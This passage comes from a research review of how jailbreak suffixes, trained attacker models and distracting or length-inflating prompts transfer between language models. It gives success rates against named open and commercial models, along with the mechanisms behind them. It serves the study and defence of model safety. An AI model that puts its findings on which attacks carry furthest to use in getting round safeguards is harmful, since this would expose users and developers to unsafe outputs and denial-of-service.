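Suffixes that pushed the model strongly away from refusal were more likely to work in every row except the last, where so few suffixes worked that the regression had little variation to explain. Similarity in meaning between two requests hardly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other.

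Ball and colleagues also tested the push with two interventions. First, they changed the search on Llama 3.2 1B so that it rewarded suffixes for pushing away from refusal. The share of suffix-request pairs that worked rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell below 1.4% at two others. Second, they had requests reworded to lie closer to the refusal direction or further from it. The closer versions were harder to jailbreak, as expected, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2). The push therefore seems to be part of the mechanism, though rewarding it improves the search only a little.

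The same mechanism may extend beyond suffixes. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery used one class of jailbreak to derive a correction to the model's internal state, and found that it also weakened very different kinds of jailbreak.

The push could plausibly explain why strength on the source predicts transfer. Suppose a model stops refusing once a suffix pushes it by 5 units, and suffixes lose half their push on a different model. A suffix with a push of 6 works on the source but has a push of only 3 on the other model, so it fails there. One with a push of 12 still has a push of 6 and works on both. If strong prompts are those that exceed the threshold by a wide margin, they can lose some of their push and still work on another model.

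It would also explain why suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B, whose safety training is harder to get past, worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's did on Llama. A search on a more resistant model has to find stronger suffixes. But Qwen's weaker resistance could produce the same result even if the suffixes were equally strong. Telling these explanations apart would require each target's direct rate and its response to random strings of the same length as the suffixes.

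### Why text can transfer when internal changes do not

Two models can respond to the same prompt in the same way while representing it quite differently. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that this is why attacks that change the input can transfer between models, while attacks that directly change the internal state transfer only if the two models' representations are aligned.

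Their simplest case is a network that turns an input x into a hidden layer φ(x), a list of H numbers, and multiplies these by a list of weights w to get its output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network has the same hidden layer, but transformed by an invertible matrix Q, with weights that compensate:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

The transformations cancel, so the second network computes the same function:

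f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

This holds for every input, including altered ones, so any change to x has exactly the same effect on both networks.

Now add a change δ to the hidden layer instead. The first network's output moves by w · δ. The second network's moves by

w̃ · δ = (Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

and in general this is a different number.

Suppose a network has hidden layer φ(x) = (x, 1) and output weights w = (2, 1), so that f(x) = 2x + 1. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives a second network with φ̃(x) = (−1, x) and w̃ = (−1, 2), whose output is also 2x + 1. If x goes from 3 to 4, both outputs go from 7 to 9. But adding (2, 1) to the hidden layer, which affects the first network's output as much as any change of that length can, raises that output by 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 and the second network's by −1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 0.

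With more dimensions, a random rotation nearly always gives a result close to this. If δ is the most effective change of a given length on the first network, the fraction of its effect that carries over to the second is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This fraction is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is about √(2/(πH)), which is 1.8% for a hidden layer of 2,048 numbers and 0.9% for one of 8,192.

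Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Noise added to the images fooled other classifiers about as well as the one it came from, but noise added to hidden layers lost most of its effect. For language models they used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed in where the representations of words would normally go, and which need not match any real words. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on another with a hidden layer of the same width. (Between models of different widths one can't even try, because the lists have different lengths.)

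Soft prompts did transfer among 13 versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, made by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving it at intervals. Fine-tuning had barely changed the model's representations. The average cosine between two versions' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes a related effect for ordinary jailbreaks. A classifier used the internal states of Llama-2-7B-Chat to predict which prompts would work on a fine-tuned descendant it had not seen, and was right about 75% of the time or more. How good that is depends on the base rate, since if three quarters of the prompts failed, always predicting failure would do as well.

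Researchers had repeatedly failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models that read both images and text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of Gupta and colleagues' paper, attributes this to the component that converts an image into internal numbers, which each model learns separately. So although an image is an input, it is in effect a change to the internal state. Text suffixes did transfer between models of this type, with success rates from 0% to 100% for a single suffix.

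That range shows the limit of the simple case, which assumes that the two networks compute the same function, so text transfers perfectly between them. Real models respond similarly to most ordinary text but may still respond differently to a string of fragments that no one has ever written. The argument explains why text can transfer, but not which prompts do.

Angell and colleagues measured neighbour overlap, which depends only on which points are nearest to which. Rotating the points does not change this, so the two networks in the example would have an overlap of 1, even though the same change to their hidden activations has no effect in common. Neighbour overlap is therefore suited to comparing how models respond to text, but would be a poor guide to whether a soft prompt will transfer.

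### How much is left for size?

None of these studies estimates the effect of size separately. Gupta and colleagues leave it for future work, and Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over both directions for each pair, which hides any difference between moving up in size and moving down. Their data could answer the question, however, with a regression such as

log-odds of success on the target = a + b₁ × strength on the source + b₂ × similarity + b₃ × the target's general vulnerability + b₄ × log(target size ÷ source size)

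A value of b₄ near zero would mean that size adds nothing once one knows the rest.

Without such an analysis, an effect of family can easily look like an effect of size. Suppose that 60% of prompts transfer within a family and 30% between families, regardless of model size. If eight in ten small-to-large tests cross between families, the average transfer rate in those tests is 36%. If only two in ten tests between models of equal size cross between families, their average is 54%. The difference in size would then appear to lower transfer by 18 points, even though it has no effect. Many published tests mix size and family in this way, because researchers tend to search for prompts on a small open model from one developer and then try them on a large commercial model from another.

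The evidence so far, including the results for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B, suggests that the size ratio between two models matters less than which models they are. Angell and colleagues also found that training a 3B Llama on the answers of an 8B one hardly changed how similar the two were. They suggest this is because smaller versions are often trained using the larger ones or the same data, and so already resemble them.

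Even if b₄ is small, size could still matter through the other terms. Angell and colleagues think a model's capacity limits how closely it can resemble another, which would make very small models poor sources for any large target. Some researchers believe models converge on similar representations as they grow. If so, transfer between large models should become easier to predict, and the tighter line above 14 billion parameters is slight evidence of this. Similarity measured on simple instructions also doesn't show whether a small model can follow a long or encoded prompt at all.

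The Pythia models would be good for separating these effects. Prompts from the two smallest transferred worst to larger models. If those two also had low neighbour overlap with the rest, and the overlap accounted for the extra distance, then similarity would explain most of the apparent effect of size.

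## Prompts written by trained models: from small open models to commercial ones

The searches that produced the Vicuna suffixes start from scratch for each suffix and usually end in gibberish. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead train a language model, which they call an investigator, to write the prompts. It reads a description of a behaviour and writes a readable prompt meant to elicit it from another model. Most of the computation goes into training the investigator, which can then write a prompt for a new behaviour without a new search.

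### How an investigator learns

In the simplest case, the behaviour is that the source model writes one exact text y. The investigator q reads y and writes a prompt x, and training maximises

effectiveness + β₁ × variety + β₂ × fluency

where

effectiveness = the average of log p(y | x)

variety = the average of −log q(x | y)

fluency = the average of log p(x)

and p stands for the source model's probabilities. ARCA, the search that Jones and colleagues ran on GPT-2, also rewards effectiveness in this sense. The variety term is there because investigators otherwise tend to settle on a single trick, such as asking the model to repeat the text. The fluency term favours prompts that the source model itself finds probable, which rules out most gibberish.

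When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the ideal investigator writes each prompt with a frequency proportional to p(x) × p(y | x). Suppose p(x) is one in a million for a plain question that produces y 20% of the time, and one in a hundred million for an odd string that produces y 90% of the time. The products are 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁹. If these were the only two prompts, the investigator would write the plain question 96% of the time, even though the string is far more likely to produce y.

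Li and colleagues first record the source model's responses to ordinary prompts, then train the investigator to guess each prompt from its response. After this step, the investigator writes prompts on the right topic, but they don't reliably produce the desired response. It then writes several prompts for each desired response, and DPO trains it to favour those that make that response more likely. Further rounds penalise the kinds of prompt that earlier rounds favoured, so the investigator has to find other approaches.

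Most behaviours can't be defined by the exact wording of a response. For these, the investigator first predicts a response that would fit a description of the behaviour, then looks for a prompt that leads to it. Another language model judges the result.

Li and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and tried to elicit falsehoods and strange behaviours as well as harmful answers. Their investigators got models to state falsehoods in 85% of cases. One target was the mistaken explanation that veins look blue because the blood in them lacks oxygen. The investigators also succeeded more than 80% of the time with strange behaviours taken from a psychology manual. These are direct rates, since the investigators were trained and tested on the same model, so they don't measure transfer.

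### From gpt-oss-20b to commercial models

In September 2025, the research organisation Transluce tested whether prompts transfer to commercial models. It trained an investigator, a model that writes prompts, only against gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. On 48 tasks, the investigator's prompts had a success rate of 89% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88% on GPT-4.1 and 26% on Claude Sonnet 4.

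These figures measure transfer because the three commercial models were not used in the training. Researchers can also train an investigator directly against a commercial model, since a judge can score the model's replies without access to its parameters. This gives a direct rate instead of a transfer rate, and a direct rate for Claude would help explain the 26%.

No whole number of tasks out of 48 gives a rate of 89% or 26%, so the rates probably average over several attempts per task. Even with only 48 independent trials per model, the 95% intervals would be 77% to 95% for Gemini and 16% to 40% for Claude, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

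A shared developer made no visible difference. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1, but the success rate was just as high on Google's Gemini.

### Larger models in the same family

In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested how transfer varies with model size within model families. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pursue harmful requests in conversations of up to five turns. The table shows how often it succeeded on 159 requests, with one conversation per request, averaged over three runs.

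| Target in training | Success on that target | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8% | Qwen2.5 14B 70.7%, 32B 67.3%, 72B 64.2%; Llama 3.1 8B 45.3%; gpt-oss-20b 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84.1% | gpt-oss-120b 75.5%; GPT-4.1 mini 76.1%; GPT-4o 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | Gemma 3 4B 80.5%; Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.8%; Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.2% |

The attacking model reads each reply before it writes the next message, so a different target receives different prompts. Its way of writing prompts carries over, but this isn't prompt transfer in the strict sense.

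Size seems to have had only a small effect. Among the Qwen models, the rate fell most, by 17 points, between the model used in training and the next size up. It fell by only 6.5 points between 14 and 72 billion parameters, and He and colleagues' 95% intervals for similar results extend three to six points either way. In the Gemma row, the rate was slightly higher on the 4B model than on the 27B model used in training, and the two Gemini models had almost equal rates.

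The advantage of staying within the Qwen family is less certain than it appears in the table. Before any training, the attacking model succeeded on 44.9% of requests to Qwen2.5 7B, but on only 23.1% to Llama 3.1 8B and 22.6% to gpt-oss-20b. Training against Qwen added 43 points on Qwen2.5 7B and 21 or 22 points on the other two models, so about half of the gain transferred. There is no such baseline for the larger Qwen models. If the untrained attacker would also have reached 45% on Qwen2.5 72B, the gain there was only 19 points, less than on Llama.

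The results also depend on an optional training term that He and colleagues tried, which fits the attacking model more closely to its training target. The term raised success on that target but lowered it on other models. For the attacker trained against Gemma, it reduced success on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 70% to 31%. For the one trained against Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced success on gpt-oss-20b from 66% to 41%. The Qwen row in the table appears to come from the version with the term, so the gap between families might be much smaller without it.

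The classifier that judged these conversations had also provided the reward in training, so the attacker could have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. To check this, He and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the attacks on the training targets. The average success rate fell only from 85% to 81%.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, provide a test with fixed prompts. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 14B model to write jailbreak prompts and ran a search on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to make them more effective. They then tried the finished prompts on dozens of other models:

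| Family | Success rate by size |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B 35.5%; 1.5B 49.8%; 3B 37.7%; 7B 41.9%; 32B 56.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B 33.1%; 4B 32.4%; 12B 43.1%; 27B 38.6% |
| Vicuna | 7B 64.8%; 13B 61.8%; 33B 58.7% |

The prompts worked best on the largest Qwen2.5 target, the only one bigger than the source, but worst on the largest Vicuna. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* likewise found that larger models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training.

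### From one generation to the next

Developers often replace their models, so a prompt may be used on a newer model as well as a larger one. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) studied four generations of Google's Gemma. Mitra ran an evolutionary search three times on each model, keeping the best prompt for each combination of approach, text encoding and type of harm. Mitra then tried all the resulting prompts on the other generations. A response counted as a success only if the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, classified it as harmful and not a refusal.

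| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Prompts from a search on that model | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Prompts from other generations | 4.7–7.9% | within 1.4–7.9% | 4.5–6.7% | 1.4–2.8% |

Vulnerability rose with Gemma 3 and fell with Gemma 4. All three searches on Gemma 3 had higher success rates than any search on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three searches per model are too few for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing two models involves six results, which can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Two of those ways completely separate the high results from the low ones, so the lowest possible p-value is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10.

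Hardly anything transferred between generations. On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, prompts from other generations did worse than the plain requests. This comparison is rough because the two sets have different mixes of topics, but it provides no evidence that the searches found anything transferable. Prompts from Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. The strict transfer rate, meaning the share of prompts that worked on Gemma 3 and also worked on Gemma 4, was therefore at most about 7% (2.4 ÷ 33.7).

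The first version of Mitra's paper counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success, which made harmful transfer look 6 to 16 times as common. Results under the stricter measure also depend on which model judges the responses. A 70-billion-parameter model checked 46 responses that the smaller judge had called harmful and agreed on 34.

Each Gemma model in the study is larger than the one before, so the study can't separate the effects of size and generation. Gemma 3 was also the first generation that could read images, and Mitra suggests that the redesign may have disturbed its safety training. Other possible causes are different training data, a change in the safety training itself, or greater capability that gave the search more to exploit. Gemma 4 can also read images and was the safest of the four, so that ability alone doesn't make a model vulnerable.

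Newer models were also not consistently more resistant to Wu and colleagues' prompts. The prompts succeeded on 41.9% of tries against Qwen2.5 7B and 60.6% against the newer Qwen3.5 9B. The success rate rose from 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro, while the rate on GPT-5.1 was between those on two older OpenAI models.

### Developer, generation or size?

Among the commercial models that Wu and colleagues tested, the developer predicts the success rate best:

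| Developer | Success rate of prompts from Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 17.5%; Sonnet 4.5 20.8%; Haiku 4.5 24.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 29.5%; GPT-5.1 32.9%; GPT-4o 36.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.2%; 2.5 Flash 39.2%; 3 Pro 47.5% |

The averages for the three developers are 21%, 33% and 41%. Differences between developers account for about 84% of the variance in these nine rates, compared with an expected 25% if the developer made no difference. Among Anthropic's models, the rate falls with size, but only by seven percentage points from Haiku to Opus. The developers rank in the same order in Transluce's three results, with Claude's rate far below the others, although the source model and method were different.

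Knowing a model's developer is less useful for predicting how often prompts will succeed on open models. Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B share a developer and a generation, yet Wu and colleagues' prompts succeeded on 50.2% of tries on the 1B model and 26.1% on the 3B model.

Some of these differences existed before the search. The initial prompts worked on 39.6% of tries on Vicuna 7B, 21.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and 18.8% on Qwen2.5 7B. The transferred prompts reached 64.8%, 41.2% and 41.9%, gains of 25, 20 and 23 points. Vicuna was more vulnerable from the start, but the search raised its success rate only slightly more than the others'. The gain on Qwen2.5 7B was not clearly larger, even though it belongs to the source model's family.

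This subtraction is valid only if both rates cover the same prompts, and one result suggests they may not. Prompts from a search on Vicuna 7B itself succeeded on 46.8% of tries on average, much less than the 64.8% for prompts from Qwen. Either the search worked badly on Vicuna, or the transfer rate leaves out some prompts that failed on Qwen.

### Filters around commercial models

An API gives access to a whole system, which may include more than the language model. A filter may block a prompt before the model reads it, and another may block the answer before the user sees it. The chance that a harmful answer reaches the user is then

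P(prompt passes) × P(model gives the answer, if the prompt passes) × P(answer passes, if the model gives it)

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 would answer 88% of the prompts from gpt-oss-20b, as GPT-4.1 did, but filters block 70% of those answers or the prompts behind them. The measured rate would be 0.88 × 0.30 ≈ 26%, which is what Transluce found. A model with no filters that refused 74% of the prompts would give the same rate, so the rate alone can't show whether most of the prompts failed to transfer to the model or transferred but were blocked by filters.

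Wu and colleagues list filters, model size and safety training as possible reasons for the low rates on commercial models, but their experiments don't separate the three. Zou and colleagues had the same difficulty with Claude 2 in 2023. The developer could settle this by running the prompts with all filters off. Outsiders can sometimes recognise a blocked prompt if the API returns an error instead of a written refusal, but a service could also replace a blocked answer with an ordinary-looking refusal.

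Prompts can also transfer poorly without filters. Wu and colleagues measured a rate of 24.0% on Llama 3.2 11B, an open model, about the same as on Claude Haiku 4.5. Mitra ran all four Gemma models on rented hardware rather than through a commercial service, and prompts hardly transferred. Safety training alone could therefore explain Claude's low rates, but these results can't show whether it does.

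### Do readable prompts carry further?

Transluce's rates on Gemini and GPT-4.1 are much higher than the 34.5% that Zou and colleagues' best single suffix achieved on GPT-4. The models, tasks and judges all differed, so this comparison can't show that readability caused the gap, but there are reasons to think it helps.

Angell and colleagues argued that ciphers transfer poorly because they depend on the quirks of each model, and the same may be true of meaningless suffixes. An investigator also has to write prompts for many behaviours, which favours approaches that work widely over ones that happen to help with a single request.

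Another possible explanation is filtering. Li and colleagues point out that gibberish prompts are easy to detect and block. If a commercial service blocks them, readable prompts will succeed more often there even if the model behind the filter is equally vulnerable to both.

Readable prompts can still fit the source model too closely, as the optional training term in He and colleagues' experiment showed. Wu and colleagues found something similar when they compared two versions of their search. One looked for prompts with high, steady scores on the source model, and the other favoured prompts whose scores changed sharply with small alterations. The steady version generally did better when the search ran on the target itself, but the sensitive version transferred better to every target. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the sensitive version succeeded on 25.5% of tries, against 16.1% for the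 steady version.

This seems to contradict Angell and colleagues' finding that prompts which work strongly on the source model are more likely to work on other models. But none of their prompts came from a search on the models they compared. When a search has fitted a prompt to the source model, a high score on that model may partly reflect its quirks, which makes the score a less reliable sign of transfer.

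Mitra's results only partly test readability, because five of the six encoding options in the search disguise the text. A better test would run the same search twice on one open model, once with a preference for fluent text and once without. Only the successful prompts would then be tried on other open models without filters. Wen and colleagues made a similar comparison with film reviews, and natural-sounding prompts had only a slight and uncertain advantage.

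## Prompts that cause wrong or overlong answers

Jailbreak transfer is hard to interpret because models differ in their safety training. Those differences have much less effect on whether a model gets a sum wrong or writes far more than a question needs, so prompts that cause these failures show how well prompts transfer between models when refusals play little part.

### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

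Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for text that makes a model answer a maths problem wrongly without changing the problem's meaning. Their main target was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. The working makes each test slow and expensive, so they searched using DeepSeek V3, which answers more directly.

V3 is weaker than R1 but the same size, at 671 billion parameters, because DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model. A second target, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is a Qwen model about a twentieth of that size that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers. These results therefore show transfer from a cheap model to models that reason at length, but they don't test transfer from a small model to a larger one.

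The search started with 1,618 problems that V3 had solved. GPT-4o suggested up to 20 versions of each problem with added text, stopping when V3 gave a wrong answer. V3 gave a wrong answer to an altered version of 574 problems. Of these altered versions, 114 also led R1 to a wrong answer, a transfer rate of 20%. The transfer rate for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was 50%.

The 20% transfer rate is too high because some additions changed the problem. Rajeev and colleagues checked the 114 successes on R1 by hand and found that only 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning. R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those, which leaves about 55 genuine errors, or 10% of the 574 problems. If 40% of all 574 problems had also changed their meaning, the transfer rate among the rest would be 16% (55 of 344).

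Some of V3's errors may also have been due to chance. If a model gets a problem wrong on 2% of tries, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries is 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰), even if the added text has no effect. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so chance probably explains less than this. Giving V3 the same 20 tries at each unaltered problem would show how much chance explains.

### Three sentences for any problem

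From the additions that had worked on R1, Rajeev and colleagues picked out three that did not depend on the problem. One is a piece of financial advice, one is a fact about cats, and one is a question that suggests a number as the answer. They added each to 225 new problems and compared the error rates with those for the unaltered problems:

| Added text | R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
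| Financial advice | 1.7 times | 1.94 times |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Suggested number | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |
| At least one of the three causes an error | 3.0 times | 2.83 times |

(The paper numbers the three sentences in its results without naming them. The table assumes that the numbers follow the order in which it introduces them.)

The paper's main claim, that the additions roughly triple the error rate, comes from the last row. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the distilled model's from about 2.8% to 8.0%. But a model has three chances to fail in that row. If the normal rates are for a single try, and errors on different tries are independent, then three tries at the unaltered problems would produce at least one error

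1 − (1 − 0.015)³ = 4.4%

of the time for R1 and 8.2% of the time for the distilled model. These figures almost exactly match the reported ones, so chance alone could produce the whole effect. Errors that cluster on hard problems would make the chance figures lower, and the additions would then account for part of the rise.

The rows for single sentences are a fairer comparison. On average, one sentence multiplied the error rate by about 1.5 on each model. The largest effect on R1 was a rise from about three wrong answers in 225 to about seven. The fact about cats had no effect on R1, although the paper's summary says it more than doubles the chance of an error.

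The suggested number also has some relevance. In one of the paper's examples, R1 failed to find a consistent answer to a geometry problem and settled on the number in the added question, as a stuck student might.

Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a news item that seems to describe a later version of the paper, reports a test on 1,000 school maths problems in which some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. Depending on the original error rate, a 700% rise could take it from 0.5% to 4%, or from 5% to 40%.

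### Irrelevant instructions for OLMo

A more recent study, *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion about transfer. It searched for instructions that have nothing to do with a task but still change how well a model does it, such as requests for a certain persona, ritual or tone. A filter rejected any instruction that mentioned the subject of the task, so one for maths problems could not contain words such as "number" or "calculate".

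Batorski and colleagues took prompts they had found for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tried them on Qwen3.5-0.8B and Llama-3.2-1B. They concluded that the prompts generally transfer poorly across both models and tasks. Both targets are much smaller than OLMo, so the test doesn't show whether prompts transfer to larger models. The scores match those of the prompts meant to raise OLMo's accuracy, so the test does not seem to include the prompts they made that cause wrong answers.

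Their conclusion about models looks weaker when the transferred prompts are compared with prompts from a search on the target itself:

| Task | Qwen: OLMo's prompt | Qwen: its own | Llama: OLMo's prompt | Llama: its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 37.8% | 53.2% | 36.5% | 38.7% |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 23.7% | 24.7% | 15.3% | 20.7% |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 38.0% | 40.2% | 38.4% | 40.4% |

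In four of the six comparisons, OLMo's prompt scored within 2.3 percentage points of the target model's own prompt. OLMo scored 89.7% on GSM8K with the same kind of prompt, but a model with about a billion parameters was unlikely to come close to that.

This is not good evidence for transfer either, because there was little effect to transfer. Batorski and colleagues also tested seven general-purpose prompts, such as one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over seven tasks, OLMo's own irrelevant prompts beat the best of these by eight points, but on Qwen and Llama, even the target's own irrelevant prompts did slightly worse than the best general-purpose one. The small models may have been performing at their usual level.

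The clearest failures came when prompts were used on a different task. With a prompt chosen for medical questions, OLMo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.7% to 14.2%, and the two smaller models scored 2% or less. The medical questions are multiple-choice, so these prompts may have led the models to answer in a form that doesn't suit maths problems. The prompt failed even on the model it came from, so the failure has little to do with differences between models.

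### Why the two studies disagree

Batorski and colleagues chose their prompts using only OLMo's scores, whereas Rajeev and colleagues chose their three sentences from additions that had already worked on R1. The later test of those sentences on R1 therefore shows that they work on new problems, but it does not cleanly measure transfer from V3. The earlier rate of 20%, or 10% after the manual check, is the better measure of that transfer.

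The two studies also differ in whether their models are related. V3 and R1 share a base model, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on R1's answers, whereas OLMo, Qwen and Llama come from three different developers.

It is also easier to make a model answer wrongly than to make it answer correctly. Rajeev and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success, and a distraction can cause one in many ways. A prompt that raises accuracy has to lead the model more often to the one right answer, which a small model may be unable to find.

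The choice of measure exaggerates the contrast. When R1's error rate rises from 1.5% to 3.0%, it doubles, but accuracy falls only from 98.5% to 97.0%, which would look like almost no effect in a table of accuracies like the one Batorski and colleagues use.

### Longer answers

The sentences that Rajeev and colleagues added to maths problems also seemed to make answers longer. They measured how often the answer to an altered problem was longer than the answer to the original by a given factor:

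| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

Sampled answers to the same problem vary in length. If the added text had no effect, about as many answers would grow by a given factor as shrink by it. The share that shrank by that factor would therefore be a simple control, but the paper does not report it.

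Other researchers have searched directly for prompts that cause long answers. Long answers take more computation, so a few requests that produce them can slow a service for other users. A model normally ends its answer by writing a special token. If it never does, it continues until it reaches a limit set by the operator. The usual measures are average output length, often as a share of the limit, and how often the output reaches the limit.

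In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for prompts that make a model unlikely to produce the token that ends its output. They studied 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. On the six base models, the outputs reached roughly 90% or more of the maximum length, compared with 0% to 40% for ordinary prompts. On the seven fine-tuned models, the outputs were up to 13 times as long as with other methods.

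These direct rates show that models across this range of sizes are vulnerable, but not that the same prompt works on all of them. Dong and colleagues also tested transfer by trying their prompts on models that the attacker had no access to during the search.

### Same family or same fine-tuning data?

In a later experiment, *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched for short prompts that make DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B produce the longest possible output. This model allows a more useful comparison because it has Llama's design and early training, but DeepSeek then fine-tuned it on R1's answers. The prompts should work on other Llama models if family determines transfer, or on Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned in the same way if fine-tuning data matters more.

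The researchers limited outputs to 4,096 tokens and tried the prompts on three groups of models:

| What the targets share with the source | Targets | Length of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama family | Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Euryale 70B, Hermes 405B | consistently below 800 tokens |
| Fine-tuning on R1's answers | distilled Qwen 1.5B, 7B and 32B; R1 itself (671B) | usually above 800 tokens, often reaching the limit |
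| Neither | Devstral Medium, Gemini 2.0, Kimi v2, Mistral Nemo | mostly below 800 tokens |

(R1 is in the second group because it is the source of the data.)

Li, Wang and colleagues report the results as curves and describe them with these two thresholds, so they give no exact transfer rate. Even the source model did not reach the limit every time, because it sampled its answers.

In this experiment, the fine-tuning data predicts transfer far better than the model family does, and size predicts very little. The prompts worked on a Qwen model with less than a fifth of the source model's parameters and on R1, which has more than 80 times as many as the source. They failed on Llama models between those two sizes.

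Large models can also be vulnerable to such prompts. Li, Wang and colleagues ran the search directly on eight models, including one with 70 billion parameters and two with 671 billion, and got outputs of about 4,000 tokens or more from all of them. They had failed with older models such as Llama 2, which they think could not write such long answers.

### Did the prompts transfer, or do these models just write a lot?

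Reasoning models write long answers even to ordinary prompts. In two examples from Rajeev and colleagues, R1 used 2,346 and 5,602 tokens on unaltered maths problems. An output of more than 800 tokens is therefore normal for R1, and even 4,096 tokens may be. Li, Wang and colleagues do not report the length of the transfer targets' answers to ordinary prompts, so some of the difference between the groups could exist without any transfer.

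There is some evidence against this explanation. The researchers also gave R1 hard, open-ended questions, with and without a request for a longer answer, and these were less effective than the prompts from their search. But they ran that search on R1 itself, not on the distilled Llama. Random strings of the same length as the prompts found on Llama would be a better control. If they produced equally long outputs from R1 and the distilled Qwen models, the search on Llama would have contributed nothing.

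Testing the prompts on a reasoning model that did not learn from R1 could help show whether the long outputs come from R1's data or from reasoning at length. All the models in the second group reason at length, while Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B do not. If the new model's outputs were just as long, any reasoning model might be vulnerable, whether or not it had learned from R1.

### When shared data helps

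Shared fine-tuning data did not always help prompts transfer. Suffixes from Meade and colleagues' DistilLlama2-7B barely affected the model it had learned from, probably because DistilLlama2-7B never went through that model's preference optimisation. By contrast, models trained on R1's answers learn how long to reason and when to stop, and prompts that cause overlong answers disrupt this behaviour.

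This suggests that a prompt is most likely to transfer when both models learned the relevant behaviour from the same data. That would also fit Angell and colleagues' finding that training one model on another's answers made their internal representations more alike, although Li, Wang and colleagues did not measure this similarity. The maths results are consistent with the idea but are weak evidence for it, because the distilled Qwen model's higher transfer rate could reflect its higher normal error rate.

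Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning small and large versions of Llama and Qwen on answers from two different reasoning models, which would give eight models. They could then search for prompts that cause wrong or overlong answers on each model and try them on the other seven. Family, size and fine-tuning data would vary independently, and running random prompts on each model would provide the missing base rate.

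## When an open model stands in for a closed one: same answers, different reasons

When a prompt transfers, two models respond to it in the same way, but different parts of the prompt may have caused the response in each. This matters to anyone who studies an open model to explain a closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how far such explanations carry over. They tested whether the open model, which they call a surrogate, gives similar answers to the closed one, and whether the two models' answers change in similar ways when the researchers delete a sentence from the prompt. A search for prompts also works by finding which changes affect the source model's output, so the second test bears on why prompts transfer.

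### Log-odds from two log-probabilities

Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every token t a raw score s(t). The log-probability of the token is then

log P(t) = s(t) − C

where C is the same for all tokens. Computing C requires the scores of the whole vocabulary, and an API returns only a few log-probabilities. But C cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

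log P("true") − log P("false") = s("true") − s("false")

This difference is the log-odds. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.60 and "false" a probability of 0.03, the API returns −0.51 and −3.51, and the log-odds are 3.00. A positive value means the model gives "true" a higher probability than "false", and a value near zero means the two probabilities are almost equal.

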